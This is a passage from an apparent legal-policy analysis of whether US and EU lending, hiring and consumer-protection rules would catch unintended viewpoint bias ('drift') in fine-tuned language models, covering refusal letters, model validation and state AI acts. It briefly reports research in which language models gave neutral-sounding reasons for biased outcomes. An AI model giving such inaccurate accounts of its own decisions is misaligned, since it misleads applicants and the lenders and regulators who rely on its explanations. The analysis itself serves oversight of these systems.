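Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics pointed out that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*, three years before Congress passed the credit Act. In its report on the 1976 amendments, the Senate told courts they could consider the effects of a lender's practices. In 1995 and 1997, Congress rejected bills that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination.

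The Bureau has more trouble with another part of *Inclusive Communities*. One section of the Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in home lending in words much like the credit Act's. It has no phrase about effects, but the Court still read it to cover disparate impact. The Bureau replies that the Court barely explained this, and that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intent counted. That distinction is reasonable, but in drawing it the Bureau concedes that a law can cover disparate impact without a phrase about effects.

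Under the new official commentary, neutral criteria still break the law if they are proxies for a protected characteristic "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". Drift is unintended by definition, so this provision will rarely cover it. Critics objected that intent is hard to prove for AI-driven credit models in general. The Bureau answered that disparate-treatment claims can still be brought against proxies and pretexts, and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice. A lender that discovered a disparity and kept using the model would be in a weaker position, but it could still argue that it acted in spite of the effect and not because of it, a distinction the Supreme Court draws in constitutional cases.

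It is uncertain how far lenders will cut back their testing. One anonymous commenter told the Bureau that banks' compliance programmes would hardly change, since states and private plaintiffs can still sue. But two firms that sell fair-lending analysis, BLDS and SolasAI, allege that lenders are already seeking less of this work or none. Both firms are suing over the rule, so they have an interest in showing harm. Lenders had asked the Bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their own compliance, but it declined to add that clarification.

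Federal supervision has weakened too. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations. The Act also protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. So although the law is unsettled, a lender that stops testing now takes less risk than one might expect.

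### Two lawsuits over the rule

BLDS and SolasAI filed the first suit with two non-profit organisations on May 27, 2026, in Washington, D.C. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the plaintiffs ask the court to vacate the rule, arguing that it conflicts with the Act and that the Bureau did not give adequate reasons for the change. They also object that the public had only 32 days to comment, over Thanksgiving, and that the Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, does not hold the post lawfully.

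They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so lenders are working under the new rule while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that Judge Beryl Howell scheduled written arguments through January 12, 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the Bureau.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the other case on October 29, 2026 (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), it is before the federal court in Massachusetts and challenges the same three parts of the rule: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. No ruling in that case has been reported.

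Borrowers can bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act without waiting for either judgment, and ask the judge to reject the Bureau's reading. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency. There are few precedents on either side. By the Bureau's count, two appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis, one in a decision later vacated on other grounds, and two others have assumed without deciding that the claims were possible.

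### Mortgages and state law

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over housing-related loans. As NCLC explains, the Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, repair or improve a home and loans secured on one. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but that would not overturn the Supreme Court's ruling that the Act allows these claims. A mortgage lender therefore still has a legal reason to compare groups and look for less discriminatory models. The Act's protected characteristics include disability and family status but not age, income from benefits or the use of consumer rights.

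For credit cards, car loans and student loans, the remaining protection comes mainly from the states. Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, though not all of these laws clearly cover disparate impact. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Colorado's law on automated decisions also covers lending.

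Massachusetts has already used its law against a lender's algorithms. In July 2025, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its automated underwriting for disparate impact. One input was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The company agreed to set up written procedures for testing and controlling its models and assessing their risks.

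The case shows that a state can treat a failure to test as part of the wrong, which goes further than the federal Act. But the state's approach would not necessarily have exposed drift. Investigators could find the college default rate in the list of the model's inputs and ask how it affected different groups. A language model that reads a whole business plan has no such list, and fine-tuning the model adds no new input. The state was also looking for harm to racial groups and non-citizens, not to people with particular views.

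### What a refusal letter would reveal

The 2026 rule did not change Regulation B's requirement that lenders explain refusals. A lender that refuses credit must normally notify a consumer within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be the factors that actually counted, even if their connection with repayment is not obvious to the applicant. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

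Taken literally, this could expose a model that had begun to weigh people's attitudes or life choices. Suppose our bank's applicant spent three years running an environmental campaign before opening a repair shop. The vendor model ignores those years, but the customised model treats them as a sign of poor commercial judgement. A refusal letter that gave "years spent in campaigning" as a reason would alert the applicant and probably the bank's lawyers.

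A letter is more likely to use a standard phrase. The sample form in Regulation B includes "length of employment" and "temporary or irregular employment", and either would seem to fit someone who had spent three years away from business. The official commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If fine-tuning changes only how much an existing factor counts, the letter could read the same as one based on the vendor model.

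The bank may not know the real reason either. With a simple scorecard, it can calculate how many points each factor cost the applicant and report the largest losses. A language model will readily write an explanation, but Karvonen and Marks found in their hiring tests that models gave neutral reasons for biased outcomes. If the bank copies such an explanation into its letter, the letter may be specific and still wrong. A better method is to remove a passage from the plan and run the model again:

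cost of a passage = mark without the passage − mark with it

If the repair shop's plan scores 5 with the passage about the campaign years and 7 without it, the passage lowered the score by two marks. Repeating the comparison with the vendor model would show whether fine-tuning introduced the penalty. Regulation B requires accurate reasons but does not prescribe a method for finding them.

A lender could learn more from all its refusal letters together than an applicant could from one. If "irregular employment" appeared in 6% of refusals before fine-tuning and 14% afterwards, with a similar mix of applicants, the lender would have good grounds to investigate. The notice rule doesn't require lenders to make this comparison. It also doesn't cover applicants who accept a smaller or more expensive loan than they requested, because Regulation B does not treat an accepted counteroffer as a refusal.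 An applicant charged an extra half a percentage point because of their views might therefore never receive a statement of reasons under the rule.

### Guidance on model risk

Banks also test models to protect themselves from losses. From 2011, their main reference was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC. It called for banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate it after material changes. Validation is an independent check that a model works as intended. The letter was written before generative AI and made no exception for it.

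Three federal bank regulators replaced the earlier model risk guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no fixed interval for reviews, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

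A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers our bank's scoring model but not the language model that supplies the management mark. Banks should still choose suitable controls for tools the guidance does not cover, but the regulators do not specify which ones.

Reviewing the scoring model could indirectly lead a validator to the language model. SR 26-2 treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk and includes a critical look at them in testing, so the validator should ask how the bank produces the management mark. If the language model only writes a summary for a loan officer, no covered model uses its output, and the validator doesn't have this reason to examine it.

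More specific guidance may follow. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request collects comments and does not require anyone to test a model. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

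### Validating a fine-tuned model

A bank could still choose to apply SR 26-2 to its language model. It would begin with a clear statement of purpose, recording what the fine-tuning was meant to change. For our bank, the purpose might be to grade business plans the way its best loan officers would.

Validators would then examine the model's conceptual soundness, which includes its design, assumptions and choice of training data. They could read all 200 memos in a few days. But a slant is hard to see in documents that all seem professional, and validators from the same bank may share the memo writers' outlook. Where theory is of little help, the guidance allows validators to compare the model with other models as an alternative. A comparison with the vendor model could reveal drift if validators looked at individual marks and not just overall accuracy.

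Outcomes analysis, the next component, compares a model's output with what later happened. Suppose the bank approves 6,000 of 10,000 applications, and 180 of those borrowers (3%) default. Fine-tuning then leads the model to reject 100 of those 6,000 applicants because of a viewpoint cue and approve 100 others with a 4% default rate instead. The expected number of defaults rises from 180 to 181. No validator would notice that increase, and the bank would never learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

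Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. SR 26-2 prescribes no formula, but banks often use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each band of scores before and after a change:

index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

This would detect a model that had started marking everyone more harshly. But if 100 applicants fall from a mark of 7 to a mark of 5 while 100 others rise from 5 to 7, the share of applicants at each mark stays the same and the index is zero. Drift that favours one outlook over another could produce this pattern.

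The most useful passage in the guidance concerns vendor products. When a bank customises a vendor's model, sound practice includes documenting, justifying and evaluating the adjustments. A validator who applied this rigorously would run the same business plans through the vendor's model and the customised one, and ask for a reason for each changed score. If some of the plans contained viewpoint cues, this would be a value test. The comparison requires access to both models, but not to the vendor's code or training data, which the guidance acknowledges the vendor may not disclose.

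The timing of checks is also better than under New York's hiring law. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, and its frequency depends partly on how often and how much the model changes, so a new round of fine-tuning would be a natural time to check it again. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation, with tighter limits or closer monitoring.

The guidance doesn't give validators a reason to look for drift. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A validator following that definition would check whether the customised model predicts losses well, but would have little reason to look for unfair treatment that costs the bank nothing. Some of that treatment used to expose the bank to liability under the effects test. Regulation B no longer includes that test, so a validator has less reason to count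 a disparity as a financial risk, at least outside mortgages and states with stricter rules.

### Summaries and chatbots

When a language model only assists loan officers, group comparisons have one advantage over validation because they measure the lender's final decisions, however it reached them. If a drifted model wrote colder summaries of women's files and officers then refused more women, the approval rates would show the difference even if nobody had tested the summaries. The lender might blame the officers, though, because they made the decisions and approval rates would not show what had influenced them.

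A chatbot may put someone off applying for a loan. That person then appears in neither the approval figures nor the refusal letters, so there is no decision to compare. Regulation B separately bans discouraging applicants, but the 2026 rule narrowed that ban too. It used to cover statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a protected characteristic. As Cooley explains, a lender now breaks it only if it "knows or should know" that its statement would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of that characteristic. For example, a lender may not tell a retired person not to bother applying.

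A chatbot's messages are written words, so the ban presumably covers them. It is less clear whether a lender "should know" what its chatbot writes. A lender that fine-tuned the model and never tested it could claim it didn't know, but published research on drift makes that claim less convincing than it would have been a few years ago. Saved conversations would provide evidence if someone read them. But even the old ban would not have covered a chatbot that discouraged a gun shop owner because of the owner's politics.

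## Do newer laws on automated decisions look further?

Newer laws on automated decisions cover more of a firm's AI tools than New York City's hiring audit does, and some would leave records that could show an investigator signs of drift. None of them expressly requires a firm to compare its customised model with the vendor model. Colorado's 2024 act went furthest in the United States. It would have made firms reassess a tool after certain changes, but the state repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), relies mainly on notices, records and explanations.

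| Law and start date | Covers a customised language model? | Testing or documents | New check after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (repealed before it started) | Yes, if a substantial factor in a major decision | Yearly impact assessment | Yes, if the change created a foreseeable risk of discrimination |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (January 1, 2027) | Yes, if it materially influences a major decision | Records and explanations, no test | No, but tool vendors must tell customers about material updates |
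| California employment rules (October 1, 2025) | Yes, in employment decisions | Four years of records; testing counts as evidence | No, but an old test is weaker evidence |
| California privacy rules (January 1, 2027) | Only if it largely replaces human judgement | Risk assessment | Yes, within 45 days of a material change |
| Illinois HB 3773 (January 1, 2026) | Yes, in employment decisions | Notice, no test | No |
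| New Jersey disparate-impact rules (December 15, 2025) | Yes, like any other practice | No duty to test | No |
| Texas AI act (January 1, 2026) | Yes | No duty to test | No |
| EU AI Act (December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit) | Yes, for hiring and personal credit | Risk management, data checks, testing, logs | Yes, after a substantial, unplanned modification |

### What Colorado's first act would have required

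Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024. It was the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on companies that build or use "high-risk" systems (Byte Back, 2026). A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about someone, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. AI-generated content about a person could be a substantial factor if someone based the decision on it. The act would therefore have covered our employer's CV ranking, and probably its CV summaries if recruiters relied on them.

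The duty of care concerned algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on a protected characteristic. The act's list of protected characteristics included race, sex, age, religion and limited proficiency in English, but not political opinion. Most firms using a high-risk system would have needed a risk-management programme and a yearly impact assessment. In the assessment, they would have had to analyse the risk of discrimination, state the metrics they used to judge performance, and explain how they monitored the system.

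The act also treated customisation as a reason for closer scrutiny. A firm that customised a system with its own data had to describe the categories of that data in its assessment. Firms with fewer than 50 employees could skip the assessment, but not if they had trained the system on their own data. These provisions would have put our employer's fine-tuning on record, which New York's audit summary does not do. But the entry might have read "questions and answers on HR policy", which would have given few readers reason to suspect a problem.

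A firm also had to complete a new assessment within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification". An employer that retrained its model in March would have had until June, rather than until the next yearly review. But the act defined such a modification as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, so the employer had to judge whether the risk was foreseeable before assessing it. Since nobody had linked drift to a gap between demographic groups, an employer could have argued in good faith that its fifty HR answers created no such risk.

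If drift had lowered women's scores, a serious assessment would probably have found the disparity, and the record of customisation would have suggested a cause. But assessors would have had no reason to mention drift that lowered the scores of gun-rights volunteers of both sexes equally.

### xAI's lawsuit and the repeal

xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the act's planned start on June 30. It accused the state of trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Mealey's (2026), in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI also called key provisions unconstitutionally vague and argued that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee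 of equal treatment by the state.

On April 24, the federal government moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The Justice Department objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and that it exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Jenner & Block explain that, in the department's view, liability for disparate impact compels discrimination and distorts what models produce.

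If that is right, a law against one kind of bias could cause ideological drift. The HR training set's effect on GPT-4.1 gives this some support. A Colorado employer that fine-tuned its model on fairness-minded answers to close a gap in its rankings might also have changed what the model wrote about policing. But the act did not require any training, so the employer could instead have returned to the vendor model, changed a cut-off score or stopped using the tool. The act's impact assessment would not have measured any such side effect, because it dealt with discrimination and not with the model's opinions.

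No court ruled on these arguments before the repeal. On the day the Justice Department intervened, it, xAI and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that Weiser also told the court he would not enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it.

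Polis signed the replacement on May 14. The lawsuit added pressure but was not the only cause. Lawmakers had been working on a revision since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The case was still ongoing after the repeal, according to Gibson's June 1 case summary, *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that it could delay the new act. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January 1, 2027 as the starting date.

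### What the replacement covers

The new act drops the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) notes. A Colorado employer can therefore start using a CV screener without checking it for discrimination, let alone drift, although the state's ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to the results.

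Colorado's act covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This threshold is lower than New York City's. If our employer's recruiters gave the model's ranking the same weight as a writing test, the city would probably not require an audit, but Colorado's act would apply. The act also covers lending, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits, with special provisions for some of these fields.

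The new act covers AI summaries less fully than the 2024 act did. It excludes AI that only summarises or organises information for a person to review, as long as it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the decision. A drifted model could describe some applicants' careers more coldly than others' without coming under the act. Lawyers could dispute this, because choosing what to stress in a CV is itself a kind of inference.

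The act does not cover a chatbot that meets two conditions: nobody configures or intends it for use in consequential decisions, and an acceptable-use policy prohibits that use. Our employer's staff assistant could meet both. The industry association CCIA (2026) has complained that the first condition leaves vendors of general-purpose models unsure whether the act applies to them, since a customer may later configure the model for hiring without telling them.

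### Who hears about a retrained model

Colorado's new act requires developers to tell the firms that use their systems about any "material update". The definition includes changes to model parameters (the weights), so it clearly covers fine-tuning. An update is material if the developer knows or should know that it is likely to affect the system's outputs in a way that matters for its intended use. A vendor that retrained its screener on new examples of good HR practice might have to tell hundreds of employers.

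Such a notice would give those employers a reason to check the new version, but it need not contain test results. The notice also depends on the vendor foreseeing the effect. A vendor that retrained the screener to write in a friendlier style might not expect the rankings to change, and the act does not require it to check whether they have.

When an employer fine-tunes the model itself, there is no notice, because the act does not count a firm as a developer if it builds a system for internal purposes and doesn't supply it to anyone else. For three years after a decision, the employer must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that it complied, which "may include" version identifiers and changelogs. An investigator who obtained them might learn that the model changed in March, but not how its answers or rankings changed.

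The phrase "intentional and substantial modification" remains from the 2024 act but now means a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended or documented use. Fine-tuning a CV ranker does not meet that definition if the system still ranks CVs, however much the fine-tuning changes how it ranks them.

### What a rejected applicant could learn

A firm must explain an adverse outcome within 30 days if a covered system materially influenced it. The explanation must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and tell the person how to request more information, including the system's version number if it has one. Applicants rejected in February and April could compare version numbers and discover that different versions had assessed them. This would be only weak evidence of drift, but New York's audit summary does not provide it.

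The attorney general's draft rules would go further. The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a firm to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and a reference to internal standards would not be enough. If the system had inferred something about the person, the firm would have to state the inference and the data behind it. In one example, an employer rejects an applicant after inferring their socioeconomic status from their work history and location.

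This could expose drift in our employer's model. Suppose the retrained model treats volunteering for a gun-rights group as a sign of poor judgement. The rejection letter would have to mention both the volunteering and the inference. Under the draft, a firm would also break the law if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for its decision. As with a lender's refusal letter, the employer could be confident of its reasons only after running the CV again without the line about volunteering, so the duty to explain would in practice require testing.

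It is uncertain how much of this will survive. The department issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions of the revised draft still went beyond the statute. The Colorado attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

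A rejected applicant may also ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply defer to the system. This could help an individual applicant, but it is a poor way to discover a pattern. In the earlier hiring example, the drifted model rejected 39 volunteers whom the vendor model would have selected. If one in twenty of them asked for a review, human reviewers would see about two of these cases, possibly months apart.

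Enforcement will probably be light. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 firms normally get 60 days to fix a violation if it can be corrected. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would need two-fifths of one employee's time. Crenshaw quotes the department's statement that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Drift is unintended, so a firm that never looked for it would not be an obvious target.

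### California's two sets of rules

California's civil-rights and privacy agencies have each issued rules. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced employment rules that took effect on October 1, 2025. They cover computational systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. That includes our employer's ranking, and probably a CV summary too, since the definition has no exception like Colorado's.

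Lawyers disagree about whether California's AI employment rules require testing. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, say they do, while a Bloomberg Government headline, *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits*, suggests the requirement is indirect. The second description fits the text better. According to Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025), the rule makes anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence for a discrimination claim or the defence. An employer may skip testing, but a rejected applicant's lawyer can use that against it.

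The rule lists what matters about a test, including its quality, scope and recency. If our employer tested its model in January and retrained it in March, the January result would be weak evidence about an applicant it rejected in May. That gives the employer a reason to test again after each round of fine-tuning, but only for discrimination based on characteristics that California's employment discrimination law protects.

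Employers must also keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for four years, as Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) explains. Under the rules, that data includes whatever an employer used to customise the system. The fifty HR answers would therefore still exist when a case came to court, and an expert could train the vendor model on them again and measure what changed. But no rule requires anyone to preserve the vendor model, so once GPT-4.1 shuts down, an employer could have the complete training file with no baseline model to compare against.

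The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027 and have a much higher threshold. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover only businesses above a certain size or level of data use, and only systems that substantially replace human decisions. They don't cover a system if a person understands its output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. The rules apply if our employer automatically interviews the top thirty names, but not if a trained recruiter reads the CVs and can change the order.

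A business covered by the rules must tell people about the system before using it and let them either opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. There is an exception for tools that only assess a candidate's ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on the exception would be wise to have evidence on both points and to renew it after the tool is retrained.

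The rules also require a risk assessment, which the business must update within 45 days of a material change. A change is material if it creates new negative impacts on people, makes known ones worse or more likely, or weakens the safeguards. Unlawful discrimination is one of the impacts to consider. This is the closest current US law comes to Colorado's abandoned reassessment, and it has a similar weakness, because a business that doesn't test its retrained model may not know that the impacts have changed. Lenders may also avoid much of this requirement, because California's rules exempt several kinds of data that Colorado's act covers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

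### Results in Illinois and New Jersey, intent in Texas

Illinois and New Jersey focus on the effects of a firm's decisions. HB 3773, which amended the Illinois Human Rights Act from January 1, 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating on the basis of a protected characteristic. Its definition of AI expressly includes generative AI. The law covers hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and the terms of employment, so it could apply even to our employer's staff assistant if a manager relied on the assistant's answer to discipline someone. Employers must tell staff and applicants that they use AI for these purposes, but the law doesn't require them to test the AI or reassess it after a change.

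In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules on disparate impact that cover credit and housing as well as employment. The rules treat automated tools like any other practice that can harm a protected group, and a firm can defend a harmful practice much as it can under Title VII. They matter more now that the CFPB has removed the effects test from federal credit regulation. If our bank's drifted model refused more women than men in New Jersey, the women could still base a claim on the disparity.

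By contrast, Texas's AI act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or using a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. The impact ratio of 0.63 from the earlier example could support a claim in Illinois or New Jersey, but in Texas a firm that had never noticed its model's drift would almost certainly not be liable under the act.

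The Texas act lets the attorney general demand a general description of a system's training data, performance metrics and monitoring after a complaint. It also gives firms a defence if they discover a violation through their own tests or follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. But unintended bias is not a violation, so the defence gives firms little reason to look for drift.

### The EU's duties for hiring and credit systems

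The EU AI Act treats systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. It doesn't list lending to companies, so it might not cover our bank's model for small firms' business plans, except perhaps where the borrower is a sole trader. Some systems that only perform preparatory tasks are exempt, but not if they profile people, as a model that ranks applicants by their personal qualities does.

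These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The rules cover systems already in use on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. A firm that had customised its model in 2026 would therefore have a reason to describe any later fine-tuning as minor.

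Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name. An employer that builds its own CV ranker on a vendor model would generally count as a provider. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, including reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and must test the system before use against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The act does not specify the metrics, so a provider could meet the testing duty poorly by using impact ratios alone, or better by including a value test.

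A more specific duty requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take steps to reduce them. Our employer's fifty HR answers are training data, but they describe no applicants, so a check for missing demographic groups would find little to examine. The relevant bias is in the outlook the answers share, and an examiner who never tested the trained model's answers could miss it.

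High-risk systems must also be appropriately accurate, but checking accuracy would not reveal much, since GPT-4.1's maths scores barely changed when its politics did. The logging rules are more promising, because systems must automatically record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and firms must keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must analyse performance after launch, and employers and lenders must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the logs included applications and scores, an analyst could run February's applications through April's model and compare the results. The act does not require this comparison, and privacy rules may limit how long a firm can keep the applications.

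After a "substantial modification", a system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which its provider establishes that it meets the act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Fine-tuning that made a CV ranker discriminate could qualify. But a provider can avoid a new assessment for routine retraining by describing it in the original one, and providers of hiring and credit systems carry out the assessment themselves. The provider's duty to manage risks continues whether or not a new assessment is needed.

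The act also requires some organisations to write a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms it could cause them, and update the assessment when the facts change. The duty applies to lenders that assess individuals' credit, certain insurers, and public bodies and private companies that provide public services. Ordinary private employers, including the one in our example, don't have to write one.

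### Does political bias threaten a fundamental right?

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, including "political or any other opinion". The AI Act refers to the Charter when it explains which rights it protects. On the face of it, then, a provider looking for risks to fundamental rights should check whether its CV ranker treats a gun-rights volunteer differently from a gun-control volunteer.

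This reading is open to challenge because the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but does not generally regulate private employers. The main EU directive on equal treatment at work covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In *WABE* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice distinguished "religion or belief" in that directive from political opinion. A private employer that rejects an applicant for their politics may therefore break no EU discrimination law, though it may break a national one.

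But the duty to check data covers two alternatives, discrimination that EU law prohibits "or" a negative impact on fundamental rights. The second would add little if it covered only what the first already prohibits. The act is also meant to prevent harm before it occurs, and a provider can be required to reduce a risk even if the person harmed could not sue under the Charter. The broader reading seems stronger to me, but it remains untested because the duties have not begun to apply.

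EU data-protection law makes political bias harder to test for, because it treats political opinions as sensitive and restricts firms from recording them. An employer could hardly ask applicants how they vote in order to calculate an impact ratio by party. Paired CVs avoid this problem because the people in them are invented, so the test requires nobody's real opinions.

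## Do consumer-protection or political-neutrality rules reach it?

Consumer-protection and political-neutrality rules can punish some consequences of ideological drift, but they would seldom reveal it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against false claims once they hear of them. Federal agencies must now ask about political neutrality when they buy language models, but that rule doesn't bind private employers or lenders. Laws in some places forbid employers to reject people for their politics, but hardly any require employers to check whether their software does so.

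### What the FTC has to prove

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The FTC enforces it after the fact, by investigating a firm and then suing or settling, and Section 5 doesn't require routine audits. Consumers can't sue under the Act, but every state has a similar law that its attorney general enforces and that usually lets consumers sue too. Banks fall outside the FTC's authority, but their own regulators enforce much the same ban.

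To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning that it would affect their choices. The agency need not prove intent or, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out in comments to the FTC, show that any particular consumer was misled. An advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. This is the closest Section 5 comes to requiring testing, and a firm can avoid the requirement by making no factual claim.

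A practice can be unfair even if the company made no claim about it. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which several agencies issued under President Biden, mentions an FTC order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The order banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance and required it to adopt safeguards for any similar system in future. One of the FTC's complaints was that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. A failure to test can therefore contribute to a violation, but the order bound only Rite Aid.

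### An assistant advertised as neutral

Suppose a tool vendor fine-tunes a staff assistant on the fifty HR answers from the running example and advertises it to employers as "politically neutral on every topic". After the fine-tuning, the assistant leans left on policing. The claim is express, and buyers with a politically mixed workforce would probably care about it, so the FTC's difficulty would be proving it false. The vendor could reply that "neutral" is too vague to be true or false, and researchers disagree about how to measure neutrality.

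The FTC might do better to ask what evidence the vendor had for its claim of neutrality. In December 2024, it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software, of advertising its product as free of gender and racial bias without the evidence to support that. The settlement required the company to back any such claim in future with competent testing. A vendor would be in a similar position if it called its customised model politically neutral without ever testing it on political questions.

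The FTC would compare the customised model with its advertising, not with the vendor model, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers. For example, customising GPT-4.1 with the balanced economics answers made it drift towards the centre, so it matched a claim of neutrality better than before. An uncustomised vendor model could also breach the same claim.

The employer in our example has made no such claim. It built the assistant for its own staff and did not sell it, and a rejected applicant bought nothing from it. Many state laws also limit private lawsuits to people who bought something for personal or household use, which would exclude an employer that bought a slanted screening tool.

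### A shop's wellness chatbot

An online shop that sells supplements might fine-tune a chatbot on its own marketing copy. In the drift experiments, similar training made a model more credulous about health claims, even when every fact in the training answers was correct.

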